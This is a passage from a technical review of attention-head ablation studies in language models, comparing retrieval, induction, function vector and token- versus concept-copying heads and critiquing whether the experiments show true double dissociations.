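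Wu and colleagues also concluded that the ablated models could still write fluently, because their wrong answers were well-formed sentences. They gave examples but did not measure how well the models predicted ordinary text. In one of the stranger examples, a model with 100 retrieval heads removed was asked to paraphrase a sentence about a forest and wrote of "murmurous shapes" that "say colossal tales". Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, found that models with too many heads removed fell into incoherent repetition, and that removing more than 60 retrieval heads from Llama-3.1-8B reduced its accuracy on a mathematics test to below 10%.

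The study doesn't include a reverse ablation, such as removing heads tied to stored knowledge to see whether the direct MMLU score falls while the news score stays about the same. Removing random heads can't replace this test, because MMLU was only 1.6 points lower after removing 50 random heads than after removing 50 retrieval heads.

### Multiple-choice questions also require retrieval

A later experiment complicates the MMLU result. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) removed only 20 heads from Llama-3.1-8B, and its MMLU score fell from 68.1% to 38.1%. They had chosen the heads with a different test, in which the model is given a list of entries such as "scallops: 84" and then has to give the number for one of the words.

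Bick and colleagues argue that MMLU tests retrieval as well as knowledge because the model has to answer with a letter. Even if it has learned the relevant fact, it must find the correct option and the letter that goes with it. They traced this retrieval to two heads in neighbouring layers. A *gather head* collects the content of each option at the line break that ends it, and an *aggregate head* attends from the end of the prompt to the line break of the correct option. A cut-down version of the model that kept only these two heads in its last two layers scored 66.3% on MMLU. Removing either head reduced accuracy to about 25%, the level of guessing.

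The two heads also mattered for other kinds of retrieval. In the full model, accuracy on lists of 20 pairs fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

To measure knowledge with less retrieval, the team averaged six benchmarks that compare the probabilities of complete answers, so the model never has to answer with a letter. Removing 20 heads lowered this average only from 68.5% to 64.8%. On one set of science questions, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 49.3% when the model had to write its answer in a conversation, but only from 54.9% to 47.3% when the team scored the probabilities of the answers. Knowledge therefore survived fairly well, but a model can do worse on an apparent test of knowledge for reasons other than lost knowledge.

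Mistral-7B kept its direct MMLU score despite losing five times as many heads, which is puzzling. The models and selection methods differed, and the retrieval score may have missed the relevant heads. A head's retrieval score increases only when the head attends to the same token that the model outputs. An aggregate head attends to a line break while the model outputs "B", so this behaviour would not increase its score. If Mistral has similar heads, the ablation could have left many of them in place.

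### Retrieval heads change from token to token

Lin and colleagues recorded which heads copied the needle at each step of the answer, which a score averaged over 600 tests doesn't show. In Llama-3.1-8B, 238 of the 1,024 heads copied it at some step, but only about 13 did at a typical step. The table below gives their results for five models. The overlap between two sets is the number of heads in both divided by the number in at least one, so identical sets score 1.

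| Model | Active heads at an average step | Heads active at any step | Overlap with the fixed top 20 | Overlap between one step and the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

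These numbers seem to rule out a small fixed set of heads. When Lin and colleagues extended the fixed list for Llama-3.1-8B from 20 heads to 100, the overlap fell further, to 0.12. They concluded that even a longer list leaves out most of the active heads.

That conclusion does not follow, because the overlap falls automatically when one set is much larger than the other. Suppose n heads are active, the fixed list has k heads, and x heads are in both. Then

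overlap = x / (k + n − x)

Since x cannot be larger than n, the denominator is at least k, so x is at least k times the overlap. With a list of 100 heads and an overlap of 0.124, an average of at least 12.4 of the 13.0 active heads were on the list. If all of them had been on it, the overlap would still have been only 0.13.

| Fixed list for Llama-3.1-8B | Overlap | Active heads on the list (at least), out of 13.0 |
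|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 0.351 | 7.0 |
| Top 50 | 0.211 | 10.5 |
| Top 100 | 0.124 | 12.4 |

By the same calculation, the top 100 contained about nine tenths or more of the active heads in each of the other four models. These results are still consistent with a fixed set of heads, but the set is larger than 20. In Llama-3.1-8B, about a tenth of the heads do nearly all the copying, and different members of this group are active at different tokens. The other heads among the 238 copy only occasionally. A model can still report part of a needle after losing its top 20 heads partly because up to six of the 13 heads active at a typical step may remain.

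Lin and colleagues also removed the active heads. At each step, they ran the intact model, noted which heads copied the needle, discarded the token, and reran the step without those heads. This did far more damage than removing the same number of heads from the top of the fixed list or at random. The result held when they used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different passages, and counted heads as active if they attended strongly to the relevant facts.

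The comparison favours the changing set, though. The experimenters chose it by looking at which heads attended to the correct token in the same test they then scored, which breaks the third of the five checks. A fixed list has to work for texts that were not used to choose it. The changing set also includes more heads over a whole answer, even though the number at each step is similar. The experiment shows that the heads active at a given moment matter at that moment, but not that they form a better general description of the ability.

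As Lin and colleagues removed more of the active heads, other heads began to copy the needle in their place, including between about 4.5 and 7 of the fixed top 20 at the peak of each answer. Even so, accuracy fell from 100% to zero by the time they had removed 20 heads per step. The model had to reproduce a long random string without error, so partial compensation by the new heads would look like complete failure. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, it would have earned partial credit.

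Choosing heads at each step sometimes improved question answering. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues used five heads to select which parts of a text the model could read before answering a HotpotQA question. Llama-3.1-8B answered 45.6% of questions exactly right with heads chosen at each step and 39.8% with a fixed set of five. Llama-3.2-3B did better with the fixed heads, at 42.8% against 38.4%, and the difference was less than two points for the other three models.

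### Better ways to find the heads

The retrieval score does not pick out the heads that matter most, even for the needle test itself. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, scored heads by how much attention they give to the relevant passage while the model reads the question. Their score, which they call the QRscore, is

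QRscore = (1/|q|) Σ A(t, d), summed over every question token t and every passage token d

where |q| is the number of tokens in the question and A(t, d) is the attention from t to d. The head doesn't have to copy anything, and the score does not depend on the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues chose their heads, which they call QRHeads, using 70 questions about long chat histories.

Removing the top 32 QRHeads from Llama-3.1-8B made it fail the needle test almost completely. Removing the top 32 heads by the original retrieval score did much less damage, even though that score comes from the needle test. Only eight heads were on both lists, which is more than the one expected by chance but far too few to treat the lists as interchangeable. Perhaps the QRHeads help to locate the needle and the original heads then copy it. If so, the model would have nothing to copy without the QRHeads, but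 it might still have other copying heads after losing some of them.

A second problem is that answers often use different words from the text. A passage might mention that Yuki lives near the Eiffel Tower, while the question asks who lives in France. A useful head could attend to "Eiffel Tower" but raise the score of "Yuki", and it would get a retrieval score of zero under the original method. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) therefore measured how much each head's output directly raised the score of the correct token. They calculated the contribution from positions inside the needle and subtracted the contribution from an equally long stretch of average text outside it.

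They tested this on six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, using NoLiMa, a needle test in which the question and the needle share few words. They replaced each chosen head's query with an average, so the head still produced an output but its query no longer depended on the current question. Intact Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 for overlap with the correct answers. Removing 50 heads chosen by the new method reduced this to zero, while removing 50 chosen by the original retrieval score reduced it to 0.292. Removing random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402.

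To check whether removing any heads that raise the correct answer's score would lower it, Gema and colleagues removed heads that raised it mostly by drawing on text outside the needle. This had little effect. The new method, which chooses heads by their output, was not always better than using attention alone. In Gemma-3-27B, removing 20 heads chosen by attention reduced the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for heads chosen by their output.

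The same ablation spared stored knowledge and simple arithmetic, such as naming the country that Paris is in or adding 47 and 23. To compare methods, Gema and colleagues defined a *dissociation score*:

DS = share of the retrieval score lost − share of the knowledge and arithmetic score lost

A value of 1 means an ablation destroyed retrieval without harming the other tasks. Despite its name, the measure can establish only a single dissociation, because it compares two abilities after the same ablation. The knowledge questions were also about well-known facts, which a model might keep while losing rarer ones. But the experiment extends the basic result to larger models than most head-removal studies use, and to answers the model cannot simply copy.

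### Training a model to use its retrieval heads

Ma and Okazaki used ablation to create training data. They removed the 40 heads of Llama-3.1-8B that scored above 0.1, then had both the intact and the ablated model respond to about 294,000 ordinary user requests. They trained the intact model to prefer its own responses over the ablated model's. If retrieval heads do something specific, this training should strengthen it.

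On HELMET, a collection of long-document tasks, the trained model's average score with texts of 128,000 tokens rose from 46.4 to 48.7. The largest relative gains were in citing sources, from 3.1 to 5.3, and in ranking passages by relevance, from 13.7 to 18.2. Performance on general tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge changed little. The heads that the team had removed to create the data also copied more after training. Their average retrieval score rose by 0.051, compared with 0.001 for the other heads.

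Part of the gain did not depend on removing retrieval heads. Training against a model without 40 random heads raised the average to 47.0, and training against a smaller model raised it to 47.5. In Qwen3-8B, the method gained less than one point at this length, and removing random heads worked about as well. Ma and Okazaki suggest that retrieval in Qwen3-8B is spread over more heads, so the remaining ones compensate and the ablated model's responses are not bad enough to learn much from.

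The requests in the training data averaged 64 tokens, yet removing the heads still produced characteristic errors. When asked to introduce the company Chengdu Push Biotechnology, the ablated model confused it with the city of Chengdu and shortened its street address. In other responses, the model ignored the required format or contradicted its own reasoning. Removing other heads did not cause the same loss of names. Retrieval heads therefore seem to help the model track exact details in short prompts too, making their role more like that of induction heads than the needle test suggests.

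## Induction heads compared with function vector heads

Induction heads and retrieval heads both help a model reuse words that are already in the prompt. In many few-shot tasks, however, the answer isn't in the prompt. After "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", the right answer is "late", so the model has to work out that the task is to name opposites. *Function vector heads* seem to carry information about what the task is. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them with induction heads in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* Removing function vector heads harmed few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more harm to the token-loss difference. This has the form of a double dissociation, but the token-loss difference can stay the same while a model gets worse at predicting text.

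### How to find a function vector head

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) chose heads by their effect on the answer rather than by where they attend. Their procedure for the antonym task has three steps.

1. Run the model on many ordinary antonym prompts and average the head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in other prompts, as in "hot: short, tall: cold, early:". The examples no longer show a consistent relation, so the model is less likely to answer "late".
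3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace the head's output at the last token with the average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of "late" rises.

The head's score on one prompt is

score = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced by ā) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

where ā is the average from step 1. If the probability of "late" rises from 0.10 to 0.16, for example, the score is 0.06. The final score is an average over many prompts and tasks.

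In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, Todd and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring heads and added up their average outputs for a task, calling the sum a *function vector*. When they added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model on prompts with no examples, average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. This counts only questions that the model could answer with ten examples. In Llama-2-70B, average accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%.

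A function vector is an average over prompts with different answers, so it can't contain the answer to a particular question. It had much less effect when added in late layers, which suggests that it triggers computation in later layers. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which Gemma-2-2B had to continue patterns of the form ABA. Adding a function vector raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%, but only to 13% when the researchers also switched off nine heads that normally read out the answer.

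Averaging also makes the score favour heads that write much the same thing whenever the task is the same. A head that copies the right label from a matching example writes something different in each prompt, so much of its contribution would disappear in the average. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) takes function vectors from single prompts instead, but chooses the heads much as Todd and colleagues do.

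### Two related rankings

Yin and Steinhardt gave every head an induction score and a function vector score in 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama-2-7B. For the induction score, they used the standard test with repeated random tokens. They compared the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven models the two sets had no heads in common, and in the other five they overlapped by 5% to 15%.

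The lack of overlap is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because the sets are small. Pythia-70M has 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head. Even in a model with 1,024 heads, two random sets of 20 would share no heads about two-thirds of the time. The two rankings are also correlated. In most of the models, function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads were similarly high in the function vector ranking.

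The two types are also related in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, in slightly deeper layers. Many of the eventual function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined. No head made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism. They also consider whether these heads may perform both functions, with their induction scores falling as their attention becomes more varied. Few-shot accuracy began to rise around when induction heads appeared, so function vector heads probably can't explain all of the improvement, at least early in training.

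### Removing one type while keeping the other

Yin and Steinhardt first removed the top 1% to 20% of heads on each ranking, replacing their outputs with averages. Removing either type reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function vector heads reduced it most. The gap between the two types narrowed as more heads were removed, but by then the two sets shared more heads.

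The experiments used *ablation with exclusion* to separate the effects of the two types of head. This method removes the top heads of one type but keeps any that are also in the top 2% of the other. For example, to remove 51 induction heads (5% of all heads) from Pythia-6.9B, the experimenter goes down the induction ranking, skips any head among the top 20 function vector heads, and removes the first 51 that remain.

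They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy severely. The two types mattered about equally in Pythia-70M, and the gap between them grew with model size. Exclusion protects only the top 2%, so the larger ablations of induction heads probably also removed some weaker function vector heads. If anything, this would make induction heads seem more important than they are.

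Yin and Steinhardt conclude that earlier studies, including Crosbie and Shutova's, attributed the effects of heads that are both types to induction heads alone. The choice of tasks may also explain part of the disagreement. The model had to get Crosbie and Shutova's "Foo" and "Bar" labels from the prompt, whereas a model translating a word into German has no answer in the prompt to copy.

A small effect from removing a group of heads can also hide large effects that cancel out. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, searched three Pythia models for heads that responded to the labels in the examples. Some of these heads supported the right answer, and others, which Wang calls cancellers, worked against it. On one task in Pythia-410M, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25 nats. Removing the cancellers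 raised it by 0.29, and removing both groups left it almost unchanged. Across six combinations of model and task, removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. If induction heads contain a similar mixture, individual heads could still matter to few-shot tasks even though removing them together has a small effect.

### The reverse result on token-loss difference

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. In the smallest models, removing either type of head had little more effect than removing random heads. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the difference more than removing function vector heads did, though this gap was smaller in larger models.

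| | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads removed, top function vector heads kept | Little more harm than from random heads, above 1 billion parameters | More harm, above 345 million parameters |
| Function vector heads removed, top induction heads kept | Severe harm | Less harm |

The type of head whose removal has the larger effect differs between the two columns, as the first of the five checks requires. As models get larger, the gap between the two effects widens in the first column but narrows in the second, so the pattern might disappear in models much larger than 7 billion parameters.

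The result also appears in most of the larger models, and the few-shot result held when Yin and Steinhardt replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or with the output of another random head. The random controls are less complete because the main comparison did not match the random heads to the layers of the chosen heads, although a separate experiment removed random heads from one layer at a time.

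It is harder to judge whether the test tasks were independent of the choice of heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose function vector heads using 26 tasks and tested them on 19 others, which guards against picking heads that suit a single task. But all of these were few-shot tasks, and the function vector score measures how much a head improves few-shot answers. Induction heads had no such advantage, since the researchers chose them by their attention to random tokens. Choosing both types by their causal effects would make the comparison fairer.

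Which heads count as function vector heads also depends on the form of the prompt. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that function vectors from written instructions mostly involve different heads from those based on examples. Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that vectors for the same concept pointed in nearly unrelated (orthogonal) directions when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. The heads that Yin and Steinhardt removed may therefore help with a particular kind of prompt, rather than with recognising tasks in general.

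The remaining check, that the model should still predict ordinary text about as well as before, causes the most trouble.

### How the difference can hide damage

The token-loss difference is the difference between a model's losses at two token positions, so damage that raises both losses equally does not change it. The losses in this table are invented.

| | Loss on 50th token | Loss on 500th token | Difference |
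|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Induction heads removed | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Function vector heads removed | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

The model without function vector heads is the worst of the three at predicting the 500th token, even though the last column shows no harm from removing them.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) later found this pattern in a real model. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, they repeated ablation with exclusion on models they had trained, with reference sizes from 360 million to 3 billion parameters. Some were ordinary transformers. Others were *grown*, meaning that training started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated layers until the model reached full depth. A third kind was *looped*, passing the text through the same block of layers twice.

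In all three 3-billion-parameter models, removing function vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads harmed the token-loss difference more. This replicates the crossed result in new models. The few-shot tests again used 19 tasks that were not used to choose the heads.

Kapl and colleagues also reported the loss at each position after removing 9% of the heads. Early in a text, though after the first few tokens, removing function vector heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads did. The effect of removing function vector heads then levelled off, while the effect of removing induction heads kept growing with position. In the ordinary model, the effect of removing induction heads never overtook that of removing function vector heads. The next table shows which removal did more harm on each measure.

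| 3-billion-parameter model | Few-shot performance | Token-loss difference | Loss on late tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Function vector heads | Induction heads | Function vector heads |
| Grown | Function vector heads | Induction heads | Induction heads |
| Looped | Function vector heads | Induction heads | Induction heads |

For the ordinary model, the crossover disappears if late-token loss replaces the token-loss difference. Removing function vector heads then does more damage than removing induction heads on both tests. This could happen if both tests depend on a single shared resource and function vector heads carry more of it. The steady growth of the induction effect still suggests that the two types of head do different things, but it is not a double dissociation.

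The grown and looped models do show a crossed result on late-token loss, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on subtracting one loss from another. These models relied more on induction heads overall. In the grown model, the 12 strongest induction heads came from only four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of the 12 came from just two of those four. Duplicating layers had evidently copied an existing mechanism. However, Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences between the three could be due to chance in training.

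The replication is therefore partial. The original pattern holds on the original measures, but in an ordinary transformer its second half depends on the choice of measure.

### Whether two measures are two abilities

Yin and Steinhardt used their result mainly to explain why earlier studies disagreed. They concluded that few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference measure very different things, and Kapl and colleagues' training records support this. In all three 3-billion-parameter models, few-shot performance improved during training while the token-loss difference declined, because the models improved more at predicting early tokens than late ones. The token-loss difference is therefore not a good measure of an ability, since it can fall when a model gets better at predicting the start of a text.

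Two measures can differ without corresponding to two abilities. For example, an injury could change a runner's last-lap speed without changing the difference between their first-lap and last-lap speeds, but this wouldn't show that the runner has two separate abilities. Using earlier text to predict later text may well be separate from working out a task from examples. To establish this, researchers would need several direct tests of each, such as predicting a name that has already occurred or copying a random string, with scores that don't depend on how well the model predicts early tokens.

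Few-shot accuracy also depends on several abilities. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) distinguished knowing which labels are allowed from choosing the right one. For each ability, they ranked the heads in Llama-3-8B by how their outputs affected the labels' scores, then removed the top 3%. Removing the heads for recognising labels reduced the share of answers that were allowed labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the heads for choosing between labels reduced accuracy by about 30%, but reduced the share of answers that were allowed labels by only about 10%.

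Removing induction heads had almost the same effect as removing the heads for recognising labels, so induction heads mattered a great deal to few-shot accuracy in this experiment. All the tasks were classification tasks, in which the right label usually appears in the examples. Yin and Steinhardt's average also includes tasks whose answer is a new word, and induction heads probably help less with those.

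Some few-shot abilities may depend on neither type of head. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model was given 16 sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and had to continue in the same way. The intact model did so 86% of the time. With six heads removed, it gave the ordinary sum every time. Removing the heads thus produced a clear single dissociation between ordinary addition and the altered rule, and none of the six was a function vector head.

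### Previous-token heads and induction heads

An induction head needs an earlier head to record which token came before each position. Some of the same researchers had already compared these two kinds of head in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025). They ranked heads by how strongly each attended to the previous token, or to the labels in the examples, and set the outputs of the top 10% to zero. They tested seven models, including two with 70 billion parameters, far more than most models in this research have.

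The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the first test, this is the average over six classification tasks with eight examples each. In the second, the model had to name a famous person's profession, and none of the four examples had the right profession as its label.

| Model | Six tasks: intact | Previous-token heads removed | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed | Right label absent: intact | Previous-token heads removed | Induction heads removed |
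|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 66.2 | 16.2 | 1.2 | 36.5 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 75.1 | 10.6 | 0.7 | 48.2 | 54.4 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 79.1 | 25.6 | 5.7 | 40.8 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.2 | 31.5 | 0.0 | 47.9 | 68.9 | 15.6 | 6.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 74.8 | 23.2 | 1.2 | 73.5 | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 80.6 | 33.1 | 2.5 | 79.1 | 57.8 | 1.1 | 37.8 |
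| Llama-3-70B | 81.1 | 26.9 | 0.9 | 77.9 | 61.1 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

On the six tasks, removing induction heads hurt performance more in every model. When the right label was absent, removing previous-token heads clearly hurt more in the two largest models. This makes sense if induction heads mostly copy labels, because they are less useful when the right label isn't there.

The smaller models do not show a clear reversal. The profession test had only 90 questions, and the gap in Llama-2-7B is a difference of only two answers. In four of the five smaller models, removing random heads also reduced accuracy on the six tasks by 27 to 38 points, which suggests that removing a tenth of the heads does considerable general damage.

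Even in the largest models, removing either type of head lowered both scores. The two tests also used different subjects and numbers of examples, so the missing label may not be the only reason for the reversal.

The heads that Yang and colleagues removed as induction heads may have included many function vector heads. The team selected heads that attended to the labels in real few-shot prompts, rather than heads that matched repeated random tokens. Todd and colleagues had found that function vector heads also attend mainly to the answers in the examples, and that not all of them behave like induction heads on other repeated text. Removing function vector heads as well would help to explain why the damage was so much greater than in Yin and Steinhardt's experiment.

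To test what information the damaged model still had, Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the right label from the residual stream at the last token. The classifier did much worse after they removed previous-token heads. Its performance barely changed when they removed induction heads, even though the model itself could then hardly answer any questions. Without induction heads, the model still had the information needed to tell a good review from a bad one, but no longer turned it into the word "positive" or "negative".

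Previous-token heads therefore help gather the information, and the heads that attend to labels help express it as an answer. As with the two groups of connections in Plaut's reading network, these seem to be two stages of one process rather than two independent abilities.

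## Heads that copy tokens compared with heads that copy meanings

A language model can copy a word piece by piece, or it can copy the word's meaning and write the word from that. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models use largely different attention heads for these two methods. Removing *token copying heads* stopped a model from copying nonsense text but left it able to translate, while removing *concept copying heads* did the reverse. This looks more like a double dissociation than the results for induction, retrieval or function vector heads do. But the pattern is much clearer in some models than in others, and the experiment did not test the effect of removing random heads for comparison.

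### A patient who read CANARY as "parrot"

The idea came from a reading disorder. In 1944 a twenty-year-old soldier, known as G.R., fell from a lorry, and a bullet from his own gun went through the left side of his brain. *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Paralexia* (Marshall and Newcombe, 1966) reports tests of his reading about twenty years later. He read CANARY as "parrot", ANTIQUE as "vase" and THUNDER as "storm". He knew he had to read the words aloud, and sometimes noticed an answer was slightly wrong. He read 45% of nouns correctly but only 6% of verbs, and 69% of his errors on nouns were words with a related meaning.

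Psychologists call this condition deep dyslexia. One common explanation is that people have two routes from print to speech, one that looks up whole words and another that converts letters into sounds. A reader who has lost the letter-to-sound route has to rely on meaning, and may read "canary" as "parrot" because the two words are close in meaning. People with surface dyslexia, which Marshall and Newcombe described in 1973, have the opposite problem and can read words only by sounding them out. The two disorders form a double dissociation, though psychologists still disagree about what causes deep dyslexia.

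Feucht and colleagues proposed that language models have two similar routes, with tokens in place of letters. The comparison is imperfect because the models lost the ability to copy text exactly, which G.R. still had. He could copy newspaper paragraphs correctly and repeat spoken words without error, so his difficulty was in turning print into speech.

### Two scores, explained with one word

The word "waxwing", the name of a bird, can take three tokens: "w", "ax" and "wing". To find concept copying heads, Feucht and colleagues used pairs of prompts like the ones below, in which the other tokens are random. (The random tokens here are invented.)

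| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Intact prompt | lamp ran of w ax wing | lamp ran of w |
| Scrambled prompt | six blue and go rock to | lamp ran of w |

At the second "of" in the intact prompt, a head can look back to the first "of" and find that "waxwing" comes next. The scrambled prompt contains no such clue. The experimenter runs the scrambled prompt but replaces one head's output at "of" with its output from the intact prompt. The model then reads "w", and the experimenter measures how much more likely "ax" has become:

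concept copying score = P("ax" | scrambled prompt, head's output replaced) − P("ax" | scrambled prompt)

The model has not yet begun the word when the head produces its output. A head that carried only the next token, "w", would add nothing, because the scrambled prompt contains "w" anyway. A rise in the probability of "ax" therefore suggests that the head carried information about the whole word. The final score is an average over 1,024 names and other phrases, such as "Paul Chambers".

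To compute the *token copying score*, the experimenter replaces "waxwing" with random tokens and measures how much the probability of the next random token rises at "of" itself. This score measures a head's effect on the prediction, whereas the usual test for induction heads measures where the head attends.

A head could also get a high concept copying score by copying several tokens in a row, whatever they were. To check this, the team measured how much each head raised the probability of the second token in a random sequence. In all four models they studied, the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real names. This is reasonable evidence that the heads copy meaningful units, but a familiar name is also easier to complete from a slight hint than a random sequence.

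The effects are small. In Llama-2-7B, the top concept copying head raised the probability of the second token by an average of 0.0011, or about a tenth of a percentage point. The next head's effect was about a tenth as large. Heads further down the list must differ very little, so their exact order probably means little.

### Where the heads attend

Llama-2-7B splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to copy the word, token copying heads attend to "window", the next token to copy, while concept copying heads attend to "ane", the word's last token. No token can draw on later ones, so "ane" is the first position where the model could have combined all three pieces into one meaning.

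This difference holds only on average. In Llama-2-7B, a head's token copying score had a correlation of 0.63 with its attention to the next token, and its concept copying score had a correlation of 0.44 with its attention to the end of the word. The third-ranked token copying head also attended to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a word.

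Across all of a model's heads, the two copying scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in Llama-2-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. This is better evidence of separate roles than Yin and Steinhardt had for induction heads and function vector heads, whose rankings were positively related. Some heads still ranked near the top on both scores, especially in OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In OLMo-2-7B, some heads that became concept copying heads had high token copying scores earlier in training, so they may have developed from token copying heads.

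### Lists of ten words

To test what the heads do, Feucht and colleagues gave the models two parallel lists. A typical prompt has ten French words followed by English translations of the first nine, and the model has to supply the tenth. If the last French word is "saumons", the right answer is "salmon". In other prompts, the second list contains synonyms, antonyms, capitalized forms or exact copies of the items in the first. In *nonsense copying*, the items are random tokens, such as "ence Camer".

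The team used 1,024 prompts for each task and counted an answer as correct if its first token was right. They left out pairs of words that start with the same token, since a model could get those right by copying the start of the foreign word. They then removed the top heads on each ranking by replacing the heads' outputs with averages from 1,024 random documents. The table shows the pattern in Llama-2-7B.

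| Task | Token copying heads removed | Concept copying heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Little change |
| Translating into English | Little change | Large loss |
| Giving synonyms | Little change | Large loss |
| Giving antonyms | Little change | Large loss |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Changing to capital letters | Little change | Little change |

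The results for nonsense copying and translation cross, as the first of the five checks requires.

The result for English words fits the idea that a model can copy "coin" by two routes, either as a token or as a meaning, and so can still copy it without one set of heads. Removing both sets together would test this directly, and should make the model fail. Feucht and colleagues report removing only one set at a time, which doesn't show whether other heads can copy English words too.

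The experiment also helps explain why removing induction heads had little effect on few-shot accuracy in Yin and Steinhardt's larger models. Most of the heads they removed were probably token-copying heads.

### Paraphrasing instead of copying

Feucht and colleagues also had models with attention heads removed copy whole sentences, including one from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire*. The prompt contained the sentence twice, and the intact Llama-2-7B wrote it a third time without error. With 32 token-copying heads removed, about 3% of the total, the model wrote a paraphrase. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines", replaced "in many cases" with "many times", and dropped "not without pleasure". It kept the phrase "a kind of opalescent light". Perhaps unusual words survive because few others have the same meaning, while the model can easily replace "to" with "on".

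Llama-3-8B did something similar with computer code. The original code used a four-line loop to collect every second item in a list, and the damaged model wrote a single line that did the same thing. The other three models also failed to copy the code exactly, but their versions were not equivalent to the original.

The errors in these examples preserve much of the meaning, whereas damage to copying in general would more likely produce gaps or nonsense. However, the team gave only examples and did not count how often the models paraphrased. They chose to remove 32 heads because this caused paraphrasing without stopping the models from copying altogether. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 32 heads produced a poor paraphrase in which the writer found the comments "to be, in general, true", a claim that is not in the original. Removing 16 heads left a nearly faithful copy.

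The models also had trouble when they had to write out a whole list of English words rather than supply only the last item. With 32 token copying heads removed, Llama-3-8B copied the words but left out the numbers. Llama-2-7B made up sentences containing some of the words, such as one about a woman who was in hospital after an accident. OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B copied none of the words and repeated phrases about translation or dictionaries. After the ablation, the models therefore copy English words much better when the prompt already contains nine correct answers, which show them what to do and leave only one token to get right.

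### Changing the word or changing the language

Function vector heads complicate the result for translation. In both Llama models, the top concept copying head is also the top function vector head by a large margin. Removing function vector heads also damages translation, synonyms and antonyms. This is expected, because translating a word requires information about the task as well as the word's meaning. Some of the harm from removing concept copying heads may therefore come from losing information about the task.

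Yin and Steinhardt dealt with a similar overlap by keeping the shared heads. Feucht and colleagues instead copied heads' outputs from one translation prompt into another. In an example on their project page, one prompt asks for the Italian translation of the Spanish word "niño" ("child"), and the other asks for a translation of a different word from Japanese into Chinese. When they copied the outputs of the concept copying heads from the Spanish prompt into the Japanese one, the model still answered in Chinese but gave the word for "child".

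Exchanging the outputs of function vector heads had the opposite effect and changed the output language but not the word being translated. When the team copied these outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, Llama-2-7B translated the German word into English instead of Russian.

General damage could hardly explain this result, because a damaged model might fail to translate but would be very unlikely to produce the Chinese word for "child" when the prompt is about something else. The exchange is therefore better evidence for separate roles than the ablations are, though it concerns a different pair of head types. *Translation Heads* (2026) reports a similar contrast from removing heads in Gemma-3-12B, where one set mattered for the output language and another for the meaning.

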